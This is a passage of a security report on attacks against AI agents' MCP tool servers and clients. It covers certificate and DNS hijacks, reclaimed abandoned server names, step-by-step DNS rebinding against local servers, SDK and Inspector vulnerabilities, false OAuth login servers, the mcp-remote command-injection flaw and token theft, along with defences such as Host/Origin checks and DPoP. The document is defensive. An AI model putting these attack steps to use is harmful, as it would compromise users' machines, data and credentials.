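In response to attacks like the one on KLAYswap, the CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules, now requires an authority to repeat its domain test from several distant places on the internet. The authority must refuse the certificate if too many of those results differ from its own. The rules have required at least four remote locations since June 2026 and will require at least five from 15 December.

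Checking from several locations works well against a false route that reaches only part of the internet, as usually happens when the attacker announces an address block the same size as the real one. It works less well against a more specific route that spreads almost everywhere, because all the locations may then reach the attacker. It doesn't help against a stolen DNS account or a dangling record, because the token is where the domain's records say it should be.

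The domain's owner can narrow the attacker's choices with a CAA record, which tells authorities who may issue certificates for the name. Every public authority has had to check for one since 2017. A plain CAA record still leaves an attacker free to apply to the authority it names. Where the authority supports it, the owner can also name an account and a method of testing:

```text
example.com.  CAA 0 issue "ca.example; accounturi=https://ca.example/acct/1234; validationmethods=dns-01"
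```

The authority should then reject an application from any other account, even if the applicant controls the website or has captured a dangling subdomain. But someone with access to the DNS account can delete the record.

Certificate transparency helps a domain's owner discover a fraudulent certificate after it has been issued. Certificate authorities submit new certificates to public logs, and the owner can subscribe to a service that reports any certificate for the domain. The main browsers reject certificates without proof of logging, so authorities have a strong reason to log them all. The usual HTTP libraries in Python and Node.js don't check for this proof, so an agent using them would accept an unlogged certificate that a browser would reject. Even if the certificate is logged, attackers may do their damage before the owner reads the alert. The KLAYswap thieves needed theirs for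 only a few hours.

Shorter lifetimes limit how long a wrongly issued certificate remains useful. The maximum lifetime of a new certificate fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. The same rules let an authority rely on an earlier domain test for up to 200 days now and up to 10 days from 2029. While a test remains valid, an attacker who passed it may be able to get further certificates through the same account without controlling the domain again. After a hijack, the domain owner should therefore ask the authority to discard the old test as well as revoke the certificate.

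### Protecting DNS answers

With DNSSEC, the owner of a domain signs its records, and resolvers check the signatures. The root signs a fingerprint of the key for `.com`, and `.com` signs a fingerprint of the key for `example.com`, so a resolver that has the root's key can verify the whole chain. A forged answer fails this check even if the attacker guesses the port and query number. DNSSEC would have exposed the false answers about MyEtherWallet in 2018 if the site's owners had signed the domain and their users' resolvers had checked the signatures.

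Since March 2026, certificate authorities have had to check a domain's DNSSEC signatures if it has them. Signing a domain therefore makes it harder for an attacker to use false DNS answers to get a certificate for it, even though most agents never check the signatures themselves. But DNSSEC proves only that an answer came from whoever controls the domain's records. It doesn't protect a domain whose account has been stolen or whose registration has expired, and a signed record can still point to a cloud resource that now belongs to someone else.

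DNS signing (DNSSEC) probably protects few tool servers. In 2025, owners had signed only about one in twenty `.com` domains, and roughly a third of internet users had resolvers that checked signatures. Signing also carries a risk, because a mistake with keys or expiry dates can make the domain unreachable for everyone whose resolver checks signatures.

Encrypted DNS protects traffic between the agent's machine and its resolver. The machine connects to a chosen resolver over TLS or HTTPS and checks the resolver's certificate, so an attacker on a café network can't read the queries or forge the answers. If the resolver already has a false answer in its cache, the machine still receives that answer over the encrypted connection.

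A browser may use encrypted DNS while an agent on the same laptop does not. Browsers can contact a resolver themselves, but Python and Node.js programs normally use the operating system's settings. Some systems have an automatic mode that returns to plain DNS if the encrypted connection fails, and an attacker can cause that failure by blocking packets. If the agent runs on a laptop that moves between networks, the administrator should choose strict mode, which does not fall back to plain DNS, although it can stop the laptop from reaching the login page of a hotel's Wi-Fi.

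### Protecting routes

The holder of a block of addresses can publish a signed statement, a Route Origin Authorization (ROA), of which network may announce the block and how small the pieces may be. Routers that perform route-origin validation compare each announcement with these statements and drop those that conflict. Suppose Amazon, whose network number is 16509, had signed a statement for the block in the 2018 attack:

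```text
Signed:   205.251.192.0/23, network 16509, maximum length /23

205.251.193.0/24 from network 10297 (eNet)             invalid: wrong network, block too small
205.251.193.0/24 with 16509 forged as its origin       invalid: block too small
205.251.192.0/23 with 16509 forged as its origin       valid
```

Route-origin validation checks only the last network on the path, where the route supposedly began, and an attacker can forge that network's number. With a maximum length of /23, the attacker can announce only the same block as Amazon and has to compete with the genuine route, which usually wins in much of the internet. If Amazon had allowed blocks as small as /24, a forged /24 route would have counted as valid and won almost everywhere it spread.

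The IETF's article argues that route-origin validation by neighbouring networks would have completely prevented the hijack of the root servers. That is reasonable if the attacker announces the addresses under the wrong autonomous system number. But LACNIC reports that the attackers in July 2025 forged the origin to avoid an invalid result, and that some of their smaller address blocks counted as valid because the maximum prefix lengths were too broad.

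By May 2024, signed statements covered more than half of the internet's IPv4 routes. Routers generally accept routes that have no statement, since refusing them would cut off the rest of the internet's IPv4 routes. LACNIC also found that networks apply validation unevenly, so a false route can spread through networks that don't validate.

A newer system called Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) addresses forged origins. Each network publishes a signed list of the providers that carry its traffic. If eNet claimed to be passing on a route from Amazon but wasn't on Amazon's list, a router that checked the list could reject the route. The IETF was still working on ASPA in October 2025, and its use depends on support from router makers and on each network's policy. Attackers can also forge letters of authorisation easily, so LACNIC advises providers to stop relying on them and to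 telephone a customer's registered contacts before accepting its routes.

An agent's developer has no control over any of this, but a tool server's operator has a little, because it can choose a hosting company that signs its routes with tight maximum lengths and validates other networks' announcements.

### Tool servers that disappear

Expired domains and released cloud addresses are a particular concern for agents if tool servers come and go quickly. Padilla scanned the internet for MCP servers four times in July 2026. The scan on 21 July confirmed 464 servers, and three days later 193 of them (41.6%) no longer responded as MCP servers. Padilla attributes this to test deployments, restarts of hosted programs, automated builds and developers' laptops going offline. Some of these servers may have come back online later, so two scans can't show how many of the 193 had shut down permanently.

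Servers in the official MCP registry seem far more stable. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, contacted the same 1,000 listed addresses on 24 October and 24 November. Of the 960 they could reach in October, 85 were unreachable a month later, 47 of them with TLS failures at a single host. Without that host, the loss was about 4%. Padilla's study covered a different population, which included many temporary servers that may not have been meant for others to use.

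A registry can keep listing a server's address after the server is gone. Wang and colleagues found 86 addresses where the MCP version was visible in October but not in November, mostly because the addresses were unreachable. The registry still listed 78 of them.

A server's host can also change while its registry name stays the same. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 registry entries and found that 370 of them (4.2%) had switched hosts. Kraishan considers most of these changes routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. The paper recommends that clients store each server's host and ask the user before accepting a new one.

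That advice protects a client that follows the registry, but a client with a copied address in its settings keeps calling the old host after the server has moved. If the operator then gives up the old name, somebody else can claim it, and the client will not detect any change of host.

None of these studies examined agents' settings, but it seems likely that some still contain abandoned names. An address stays in a settings file until someone removes it, and an agent with several tool servers can keep working when one fails, so the user may notice only a missing tool.

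Some abandoned names would be easy to exploit. Padilla notes that developers often use hosting platforms that give each project a name under a shared domain, such as `vercel.app` or `hf.space`. These platforms typically use one certificate for all the names directly under their domain. If a platform lets new customers take released names, an attacker who takes one gets HTTPS without passing a domain test. The agent would then connect without an error, send the access token saved for the old server, and load the attacker's tools. The token may be useless if only the old server accepted it, but a key for a larger service would still work.

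The studies by Padilla, Kraishan, and Wang and colleagues report no tool server that attackers redirected with forged DNS answers or false routes. The documented thefts targeted cryptocurrency, where an attacker can turn a few hours of misdirected traffic into money. But an outside scan would be unlikely to reveal such an attack on an agent, since a reclaimed server looks like any other working server.

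An agent's owner can remove much of this risk by deleting unused tool servers and treating any server that returns after a long absence as new, with a fresh login and a review of its tools. An operator who shuts a server down should revoke its tokens and delete the DNS record before releasing the cloud resource, because releasing the resource first leaves a dangling record. Renewing the domain for a few more years is also worthwhile if clients may still have the address.

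## DNS rebinding against tool servers on a user's own machine

A hostile web page may be able to use DNS rebinding to call a tool server on the user's own machine, even when the client connects to `localhost`. The attacker changes the address of a domain they own, so they don't need a forged DNS answer, a stolen account or a false route. DNSSEC doesn't help because every answer is genuine.

The attack targets the tool server and can happen while the agent is idle or closed. The attacker doesn't need to be on the network path, but the user has to open a malicious page. Because the page calls the server directly, no model can refuse the request, and the host's confirmation prompts never appear.

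### The same-origin policy

Browsers run scripts from many websites at once, and the same-origin policy stops a script on one site from reading another site's data. The browser identifies a site by its origin, which has three parts:

> origin = (scheme, host name, port)

`http://localhost:8000` and `http://attacker.example:8000` are different origins because their host names differ. A script from `attacker.example` can make the browser send some simple requests to `localhost`, but it can't read the replies. If a request has a JSON content type or an unusual header, the browser first sends a "preflight" request to check whether the server accepts such requests from that origin, and sends the real request only if it does. MCP tool calls are JSON, so this check gives a local server fair protection against ordinary scripts.

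The same-origin policy compares hostnames because IP addresses don't reliably show who runs a site. A large site has many addresses and may switch between them while a page is open, so comparing addresses would break it. A hosting company may put thousands of unrelated customers on one address, and those customers could then read each other's data. The drawback of comparing names is that whoever controls a name can decide which machine counts as part of the site.

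### The attack step by step

Suppose a developer is running a test copy of the customer server at `http://localhost:8000/mcp`, with no login. Van Ieperen (2026), in *Local Network Access Standard*, a master's thesis on browser defences, describes the general attack, which would go like this:

1. The developer follows a link to `http://attacker.example:8000`. The attacker's name server returns the public address of the attacker's web server and tells resolvers to keep the answer for only a few seconds.
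2. The browser loads the page, and its script waits for the answer to expire.
3. The script requests `http://attacker.example:8000/mcp`. The browser looks up the name again, and this time the attacker's name server returns 127.0.0.1, the address every computer uses for itself.
4. The browser connects to port 8000 on the developer's laptop and delivers the request to the customer server.
5. The scheme, name and port haven't changed, so the browser treats the reply as the page's own data and lets the script read it.

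The script can now request the tool list, call any listed tool and send the results to another server the attacker owns. Its requests to the tool server need no preflight because the browser treats them as same-origin. If the tools can write files or run shell commands, the attacker may be able to take over the machine.

The attacker already knows the address of the user's own machine, 127.0.0.1, and only has to guess the port, which for many tools is a well-known default. A server elsewhere on the office network, at an address such as 192.168.1.20, is harder to find. Browsers used to reveal the user's private address to any page but now hide it, so the attacker has to know or search the address range (Meyer, 2023, *State of DNS Rebinding in 2023*).

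The wait in step 2 can be short. Meyer's team could attack services on the visitor's own machine in about three seconds in Chrome on Linux and macOS and in Safari on iPhones. Attacks on other addresses took up to 20 seconds in Safari, which is still less time than a user needs to read an article.

DNS rebinding is much older than MCP. Meyer traces it to 1996 for Java applets and 2002 for JavaScript. In 2017 Tavis Ormandy used it against Transmission, a file-sharing program with a local control server. One setting specified a command to run after each download, so a web page could change that setting and run its own command.

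HTTPS on the local server would stop the attack, because the browser would require a certificate for `attacker.example` and the server wouldn't have one. But few developers set up a certificate for a test server on their own laptop.

### Five official SDKs with the same weakness

Between December 2025 and May 2026, public advisories reported that five of MCP's official SDKs had left local servers open to rebinding: TypeScript (OSV's *CVE-2025-66414*, 2025), Python (GitLab's *CVE-2025-66416*, 2025), Go (OSV's *CVE-2026-34742*, 2026), Java (OSV's *CVE-2026-35568*, 2026) and Rust (OSV's *GHSA-89vp-x53w-74fx*, 2026).

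| SDK | Flaw | Affected versions | Advisory published | Severity out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | CVE-2025-66414 | Before 1.24.0 | 2 December 2025 | 7.6 (CVSS 4) |
| Python | CVE-2025-66416 | Before 1.23.0 | 2 December 2025 | 8.1 (CVSS 3.1) |
| Go | CVE-2026-34742 | Before 1.4.0 | 2 April 2026 | 7.6 (CVSS 4) |
| Java | CVE-2026-35568 | Before 1.0.0 | 7 April 2026 | 7.6 (CVSS 4) |
| Rust | CVE-2026-42559 | Before 1.4.0 | 6 May 2026 | 8.8 (CVSS 3.1) |

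The flaws are more alike than their severity scores make them look. CVSS, the usual severity scale, changed its formula between versions 3 and 4. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1617* (2026) gives the Python flaw 7.6 under version 4, the same score as the TypeScript, Go and Java flaws. The Rust flaw scores higher than the Python one under version 3.1 only because its assessors also counted the harm from making the server unavailable.

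An attack could work only if the server used an HTTP transport, ran on the user's machine or private network, and accepted calls without authentication. The Rust advisory doesn't list the last condition, but a page without the token can't get past a server that requires one. None of the flaws affected stdio servers. MCP's security guidance already advised against running an unauthenticated HTTP server locally, as the TypeScript and Python advisories note, but doing so is also the quickest way to get a test server working.

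### Why an optional protection left users exposed

The TypeScript SDK already contained the necessary check, but it was off by default so that existing servers would keep working. Developers could turn it on with the `enableDnsRebindingProtection` option.

Testing doesn't reveal a problem when the option is off, because a genuine client's requests work whether or not the server checks where they came from. A developer therefore learns about the option only by reading the documentation. The person at risk is often someone else, who installs the finished server and can't easily tell which options its developer set.

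The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol already required servers to validate the `Origin` header to prevent DNS rebinding. But most developers get their server's behaviour from an SDK, and the rule did not protect servers built on SDKs that didn't implement it. According to Corgea's *Java-SDK has a DNS Rebinding Vulnerability*, the Java SDK did not validate the header before version 1.0.0, which violated the specification. The TypeScript and Python fixes came more than five months after the June revision, and the Go and Java advisories came about ten months after.

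A protection that is on by default can also block legitimate users. If colleagues reach a server as `tools.corp.example`, the check will reject their requests until somebody adds that name to the list. But the developer sees that failure at once and can fix it with a one-line change, whereas a missing check goes unnoticed until someone exploits it.

Upgrading the SDK doesn't protect every server, because the new defaults apply in different circumstances:

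- **TypeScript:** The check is automatic for servers built with `createMcpExpressApp()` that listen on localhost. Developers with their own Express set-up must add `hostHeaderValidation()` themselves, according to GitLab.
- **Python:** It is automatic for servers built with `FastMCP()` whose host setting is `127.0.0.1` or `localhost`. Developers who use the lower-level classes must configure it.
- **Go:** It applies whenever a connection arrives through the machine's internal address, even if the server also listens on the network. A page that rebinds to the laptop's office address would presumably not trigger it.
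- **Rust:** It applies to every HTTP server, and the operator of a public one must list the names it answers to.

Rust has the safest default of the four, because a developer who forgets about the check gets a server that refuses too many requests. Python's rule is riskier, because a developer who changes the host setting to `0.0.0.0`, perhaps to make a container work, loses the automatic protection and also opens the server to the local network.

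Listening only on the internal address isn't enough either, because a rebound request comes from the user's own browser and arrives there like any other local connection. According to VulnCheck's *Dropbox Dash MCP Server DNS Rebinding via Missing Host Header Validation*, the Dropbox Dash server listened only on that address but never checked which host a request named. The harm depends on what the server's tools can do, and VulnCheck scored this flaw at only 2.3 because it judged that an attacker could read a limited amount of data and change nothing.

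### How the Rust flaw reached a database

Dynoxide, a database program written in Rust, shows how a library's weakness becomes a product's. Its MCP server depended on rmcp, the official Rust SDK, and inherited the missing check. According to Corgea's *dynoxide*, any web page the user visited while the HTTP server was running could call these operations:

| Effect | Operations |
|---|---|
| Read data or table structure | `get_item`, `batch_get_item`, `query`, `scan`, `describe_table`, `list_tables` |
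| Change or destroy data | `put_item`, `update_item`, `delete_item`, `batch_write_item`, `create_table` |

A page could therefore list the tables, copy their contents and then delete every item. The flaw affected dynoxide versions 0.9.3 to 0.9.12, but only if the user had started the HTTP server with a command-line option. The default transport, stdio, was not affected.

The Rust SDK's developers released their fix on 9 April 2026, but the Rust advisory appeared only on 6 May, almost four weeks later. Dynoxide's developers learned of the problem from Dependabot, a GitHub service that warns projects about vulnerable libraries once an advisory is published. Dynoxide's own advisory followed on 18 May, according to GitLab's *GHSA-fvh2-gm75-j4j7* (2026). A server may still contain the old library if its developers ignore these warnings or have abandoned the project.

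### The MCP Inspector

The most serious case involved the Inspector, MCP's own debugging tool. It has a web interface and a local proxy that connects the interface to the server under test. The proxy has to start a stdio server to test it, so the proxy ran whatever command it received. Before version 0.14.1, it didn't check who had sent the command.

Lumelsky (2025), in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, explains that a hostile web page could use a flaw in the Inspector, CVE-2025-49596, to run any program on the developer's machine. The flaw scored 9.4 out of 10 for severity. The Python SDK's quickstart guide told developers to run `mcp dev`, which started the Inspector automatically. The Inspector had more than 38,000 downloads a week, according to the security company Tenable.

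Attackers could reach the proxy by DNS rebinding or by a simpler method that didn't use DNS. The address 0.0.0.0 normally means "no particular address", but on Linux and macOS a connection to it reaches the same machine. Chrome had begun to restrict requests from public pages to 127.0.0.1 but not to 0.0.0.0, an oversight that Meyer's team reported in February 2022. A page could therefore send a request to the Inspector's port at 0.0.0.0.

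The same-origin policy still kept the page from reading the reply to that direct request, but the proxy had already run the command. With rebinding, the page could also read the replies. An attacker would need rebinding to steal records from a database, but not to install malware through the Inspector.

Anthropic received the first report on 26 March 2025, and Lumelsky's company, Oligo, sent another on 18 April. The fix came out on 13 June, according to SOCRadar. The new version creates a session token when the proxy starts and rejects requests without it. It also checks the `Host` and `Origin` headers, which blocks most attacks from a browser.

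### Checking the Host header

When a browser sends a request, it copies the name from the web address into the `Host` header, and scripts can't change it. A rebound request therefore still contains the attacker's name when it arrives at the local server:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: attacker.example:8000
Origin: http://attacker.example:8000
Content-Type: application/json

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/list"}
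```

A server that accepts only `localhost`, `127.0.0.1` and `::1` (the internal address in IPv6) finds that `attacker.example` is not on its list and replies:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
```

This check stops rebinding completely if the server applies it to every request. It also stops the 0.0.0.0 trick, unless someone has added `0.0.0.0` to the list.

Checking the `Host` header doesn't stop a page from sending a request directly to `http://127.0.0.1:8000`, because the header then contains an allowed name. A script can send this cross-site request without a preflight by using `no-cors` mode, although it can't read the reply. The request could still, in principle, delete a database item. Dynoxide's developers closed this gap separately.

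Browsers don't let a page's `no-cors` requests use the JSON content type or add MCP's own headers, so a server that requires both should reject them. A server that requires neither and parses any body as JSON would run the call.

A proxy in front of the server can also defeat the check. Some proxies replace the `Host` header with the local server's own name before forwarding a request, so the server receives `localhost` even though the browser sent `attacker.example`. In that case, the proxy has to do the checking. The Rust advisory recommends a proxy that rejects unexpected names for anyone who can't upgrade.

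### Checking the Origin header

The `Origin` header contains the attacker's site in both rebound and direct tool calls, so checking it also catches the direct calls that the `Host` check misses. The Model Context Protocol now requires servers to return a 403 response if the `Origin` header is present and invalid.

The words "if present" matter because ordinary MCP clients are not browsers and often send no `Origin` header. Corgea names Claude Code and Cursor as examples. Requiring the header would block these clients, so servers have to accept requests without one.

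Browsers also omit the `Origin` header from some GET requests, including those a page makes to its own site and those that load an image. They do send it with POST requests, which modern MCP tool calls always use. But older servers and debugging tools may take important actions in response to a GET, as the Inspector did, and an `Origin` check alone would miss some of those requests.

The server should compare the whole name. Van Ieperen describes an ASUS driver program that accepted any origin containing `driverhub.asus.com`. An attacker could pass this check by registering a domain and creating the subdomain `driverhub.asus.com.evil.com`. The researcher who found the flaw went on to run programs on the victim's machine.

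Developers can test the `Host` and `Origin` checks without setting up an attack. They can send the server one ordinary `tools/list` request with `attacker.example` in the `Host` header, and another with a correct `Host` but a foreign `Origin`. Both should return 403. If the server also requires a token, both requests should include a valid one, because a login error could otherwise hide a missing check.

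### Requiring a token

A secret token is the broadest of the server's defences because it doesn't depend on the headers browsers send. The hostile page doesn't have the token, so the server rejects its calls whether they arrive by rebinding, directly or through 0.0.0.0. A token also stops other users and programs on the same machine if they can't read it. Header checks don't stop them, because any program outside a browser can set its own headers.

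The server must not expose the token. Some local tools put it in the HTML of their web interface so that the user doesn't have to type it. A rebound page could load that interface, read the token and make calls like a legitimate client, so these tools need the `Host` check as well. Printing the token in the terminal is safer because web pages can't read it there.

Tokens also make set-up slower, because the user has to copy one into each client's settings. That extra work is worthwhile for a server that can run shell commands. For a local server with harmless read-only tools, strict header checks may be enough.

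### Stdio and DNS filtering

A stdio server has no port for the browser to connect to, so rebinding can't reach it. Using stdio is the simplest defense for a server that only one program on the same machine uses. However, several clients can't share one running process.

A developer can also lose the protection by putting an HTTP program in front of a stdio server. For example, the servers the Inspector tested used stdio, but the Inspector's proxy listened on a port. Any bridge or gateway that exposes a stdio server over HTTP needs the same checks as an HTTP server.

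DNS filtering works one step earlier. Some resolvers, such as Unbound, can drop an answer that gives a private or internal address for a public name. The browser then never receives the second address, and the attack stops at step 3. One setting on an office resolver can protect every server on the network, including those with old SDKs.

The filter must cover internal addresses as well as private ones, including 0.0.0.0, which Meyer's team used to get past rebinding protections. It has no effect if the browser sends its DNS queries to an outside resolver over an encrypted connection, or if the laptop leaves the office. It can also break domain names that resolve to internal addresses on purpose. Van Ieperen lists nearly 60 domains among the 45,000 most popular that resolve to 127.0.0.1. DNS filtering is a useful extra protection for an office, but a tool server's developer can't rely on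 it.

### Browser permission prompts

Browser makers have started to close the gap in the same-origin policy. Under a draft standard called Local Network Access, the browser checks the address it is connecting to as well as the name. MDN's *Local network access* describes three kinds of address: public, local (within one network) and loopback (the machine itself). When a page from a public address tries to reach a local or loopback one, the browser asks the user for permission. In rebinding, the page comes from a public address and the second request goes to a loopback one, so the browser asks for permission even though the name hasn't changed.

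The browser offers the permission only to secure pages and blocks the request if the page was loaded over plain HTTP. This helps defend against rebinding, because a page that attacks a plain HTTP tool server this way must itself use plain HTTP for the schemes to match. Chrome has let websites apply for a temporary exemption from this rule, but an exempted page still needs the user's permission. Chromium's *Intent to Extend Experiment* set the exemption to end at version 152.

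Support differs between browsers:

| Browser | Permission prompt | Prompt also covers WebSockets |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | From version 142 (October 2025) | From version 147 (April 2026) |
| Edge | From version 143 | From version 147 |
| Firefox on desktop | From version 149 with strict tracking protection; gradual release to everyone from 151 | From version 154 |
| Safari | None as of April 2026 | None as of April 2026 |

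The Chrome dates and Safari entries come from the network-testing software company Visualware, and the Edge version comes from Esri's *What to know about new permission prompt for Google Chrome 142* (2025). Mozilla's *Control personal device and local network permissions in Firefox* gives the first Firefox versions, and Linuxiac's *Firefox 154 Adds WebSocket Local Network Protection and New AI Controls* confirms the extension to WebSockets, which are long-lived connections. As of July 2026, Firefox for Android was still to follow, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026).

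Apple's plans for Safari are unclear. Van Ieperen wrote in February 2026 that Apple had said it intended to support the standard. The same month, a Chrome engineer wrote in Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026) that the team had asked Apple's browser developers for their position and heard almost nothing.

Van Ieperen concludes that the prompts are effective against traditional rebinding and finds that they now appear for 0.0.0.0 too. But near the end of the thesis work, another researcher reported a rebinding attack that got around them by opening a new window. Chrome applies the restrictions when part of a page moves to a new address, but not when a whole window does. The user may notice the extra window, but the script may have finished by then.

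Chrome's protection had a second gap in February. According to MDN, a page from a local address needs permission to reach the user's own machine, but the Chrome engineer wrote that Chrome did not yet enforce this. A page served by a hostile device on the office network, or by a rogue access point, could therefore still attack a tool server on the laptop without a permission prompt.

People can also click "Allow" out of habit. Van Ieperen's crawl of 45,000 popular sites recorded 73 attempts to reach local addresses, many from bot-detection scripts or code that developers had left in by mistake. Users who see prompts for such requests learn to treat the requests as normal, and the prompt's wording means little to someone who doesn't know that a tool server is running.

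An agent that browses the web on the user's machine might open the hostile page itself. Meyer found in 2023 that Chrome running without a visible window was vulnerable to the 0.0.0.0 trick, just as ordinary Chrome was. With nobody there to answer a permission prompt, the outcome would depend on the automation software's settings. A developer who had granted every permission in advance to keep the agent from getting stuck would have switched this defence off. Browser developers might close these gaps in time, but the developer of a tool server can't choose its users' browsers, so the server should check every request itself.

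## Stolen credentials and false login servers

A tool server that requires a token can reject requests from a hostile web page, but the client must first get that token over the network. At the start of an MCP login, the client has only the tool server's address and gets every other address from the replies it receives. An attacker who forges one of those replies can send the user to a false login page or collect the token. In one popular bridge program, the attacker could also run commands on the user's machine.

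### How a client logs in

MCP logins use OAuth. The login server, which OAuth calls an authorization server, may belong to a different company from the tool server. If the sales agent's client has no token for the customer server, the login goes like this under the current rules of Model Context Protocol:

1. The client calls the tool server without a token. The server refuses with status 401 and gives the address of its metadata.
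2. The client fetches that metadata, which lists one or more login servers, such as `https://login.example.com`.
3. The client fetches the login server's own metadata from a standard path on that server. It contains the addresses of the login page and of the token endpoint, where clients collect tokens.
4. The client identifies itself to the login server, either by registering there or by giving the address of a public document that describes it.
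5. The client opens the login page in the user's browser, and the user approves the access.
6. The login server sends the browser to the client's callback address, often a port on the user's own machine, with a short-lived code.
7. The client sends the code to the token endpoint, receives an access token and repeats its tool call with the token attached.

The refusal in step 1 looks like this:

```http
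HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer resource_metadata="https://crm.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
                         scope="customers:read"
```

If the header is missing, the client tries standard paths on the tool server instead. Either way, it accepts several addresses from the network:

| Address | Where the client gets it | What a false one can do |
|---|---|---|
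| Tool server's metadata | The 401 reply | Lead the client to forged metadata or into a private network |
| Login server | The tool server's metadata | Put the attacker in charge of the login |
| Login page | The login server's metadata | Show the user a fake page, or attack the program that opens it |
| Token endpoint | The login server's metadata | Collect the code |
| Registration endpoint | The login server's metadata | Give the client an identity the attacker chose |

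### A false login server

If the customer server's address begins with `http://`, an attacker on the café network can answer the client's first request and name their own login server. Every later connection can use HTTPS without a certificate error, because the attacker has a valid certificate for their own domain.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the client to reject a login server's metadata if the issuer, the server identity given in the metadata, differs from the address the client used to find it. This check stops `attacker.example` from presenting itself as `login.example.com`, but it doesn't stop an attacker whose metadata truthfully gives `attacker.example` as the issuer.

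The user might notice the wrong domain in the browser's address bar, and a password manager should refuse to fill in the password. But if the user types it anyway, the attacker gets the password, which is more useful than a token.

An article from the Agentic AI Foundation argues that this chain of documents spares the agent from guessing where to log in or being tricked into using the wrong server. This is true of the language model, which takes no part in the choice, but the chain is only as trustworthy as the connection that carried the 401 reply. A careful client would also remember which login server each tool server used and ask the user before accepting a different one.

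An attacker can give a client running in a data centre an address inside the company's network, and the client will fetch it from behind the firewall. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives the example of `169.254.169.254`, where many cloud machines can obtain their own credentials. It recommends blocking private addresses, including after redirects. The client should also connect to the same IP address it checked, to prevent DNS rebinding.

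### The mcp-remote flaw

The bridge program *MCP Remote*, which makes remote servers look local, trusted the login page's address too much. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes the flaw, CVE-2025-6514, which affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 and scored 9.6 out of 10 for severity. It worked as follows:

1. The bridge contacted a hostile server, which answered with a 401 and then supplied login metadata.
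2. In place of an ordinary login page, the metadata contained a specially written address.
3. The login code, which came from MCP's official TypeScript SDK, required only that the address have the form of a URL.
4. The bridge passed the address to a library that opens web pages. On Windows, the library put it into a command for PowerShell, the system's command-line shell, and PowerShell ran part of the address as a command.

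The user didn't have to type a password or approve anything, because the command ran when the login page should have opened. On Windows, JFrog's researchers could run any command. On macOS and Linux, they could start programs but had little control over what those programs did.

If the bridge connected over plain HTTP, an attacker on the same network could answer in the server's place and supply the hostile metadata. JFrog considers this likely on local networks. HTTPS with proper checks would have stopped that attacker, but not a malicious server that the user had chosen to connect to.

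Version 0.1.16 fixed the flaw. Under the Model Context Protocol, clients should now open only web addresses, with plain `http://` allowed only for the user's own machine, and should never open them through a command shell. Clients need both rules because, as JFrog found, even an address beginning with `http://` could start a program on Windows.

### Why a stolen token works

Many access tokens are short signed documents. The sales agent's might contain:

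```json
{"iss": "https://login.example.com", "sub": "user-882",
 "aud": "https://crm.example.com/mcp",
 "scope": "customers:read", "exp": 1796468400}
```

These fields give the login server, the user, the intended tool server, the permissions and the expiry time, here 11:00 UTC on 5 December 2026. The customer server checks the signature and each field. No field describes the machine that sent the token, so a thief's request passes the same checks as the agent's.

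Attackers can steal tokens from client storage and from server caches and logs, as well as by interception, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026). Clients also have to send tokens to the tool servers they use, so a malicious server can try those tokens on other servers.

### Restricting a token to one server

Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig (2020), in *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, define a way for the client to tell the login server where it will use the token. The sales agent's client adds this to both its login request and its token request:

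```text
resource=https%3A%2F%2Fcrm.example.com%2Fmcp
```

The login server writes the intended tool server's address into the token's `aud` field, and other tool servers must refuse the token. If a malicious weather server uses the same login server as the customer server, it can't use a token it received for weather forecasts to read Dana Ruiz's record. A thief who steals a token issued for the customer server can still use it there.

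The restriction also works only if the login server supports it. MCP clients must send the `resource` value even to login servers that ignore it, and tool servers must reject any token they can't confirm was meant for them. An operator with an older login server may therefore have to replace it or skip the check.

### Protecting the code and checking the issuer

PKCE, short for Proof Key for Code Exchange, protects the code that travels back through the browser. Before opening the login page, the client creates a random secret called the verifier and sends only a hash of it:

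> challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier))

When the client exchanges the code for a token, it also sends the verifier, and the login server checks that the hash matches. Another program on the user's machine might intercept the code at the callback port, but it can't redeem the code without the verifier.

PKCE fails if the client sends the verifier to the attacker, as happens in a mix-up attack. The attacker's metadata lists the real login page at `login.example.com` but the attacker's own token endpoint. The user approves access on the real page, and the client then sends both the code and the verifier to the attacker, who redeems them at the real login server. This works only if that server accepts the client's identity, but a client that identifies itself by a public document has the same identity at every server.

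An issuer check stops this. The real login server adds its identity to the address that returns the browser to the client:

```text
Issuer the client recorded before login:   https://attacker.example
Issuer in the login response:              https://login.example.com
Client:                                    stops and sends the code nowhere
```

The internet standard RFC 9207 defines this check. If the honest login server omits the value and the attacker's metadata doesn't indicate that one will be sent, the client proceeds without the check. MCP's developers expect a future revision to require login servers to send the value.

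### Binding a token to a key

The measures so far don't help once a thief has a token for the right server. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, describe a token that works only together with a private key. The client generates a key pair, and the login server puts a hash of the public key into the token. With each request, the client sends the token and a newly signed proof:

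```json
{"jti": "k3Vd8-unique-id",
 "htm": "POST",
 "htu": "https://crm.example.com/mcp",
 "iat": 1796465100,
 "ath": "<hash of the access token>"}
```

The proof contains a unique number, the request's method and address, the time and a hash of the token. The proof's header, not shown here, contains the public key. The server verifies the signature and checks that the key's hash matches the one in the token.

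Imagine that a company's traffic-inspection product decrypts the sales agent's connection and stores copies of its requests, and that an attacker steals one. The agent sent the request at 10:05, and the attacker tries to use it at 10:20. With a plain token, the attacker attaches it to a new tool call, and the server returns whatever the sales agent could have read. This works until the token expires at 11:00. If the token is bound to a key, the attacker has three options:

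| What the attacker sends at 10:20 | Customer server's response |
|---|---|
| The token alone | Refuses, because there is no proof |
| The token and the copied proof | Refuses, because the proof is 15 minutes old |
| The token and a new proof signed with the attacker's key | Refuses, because the key doesn't match the token |

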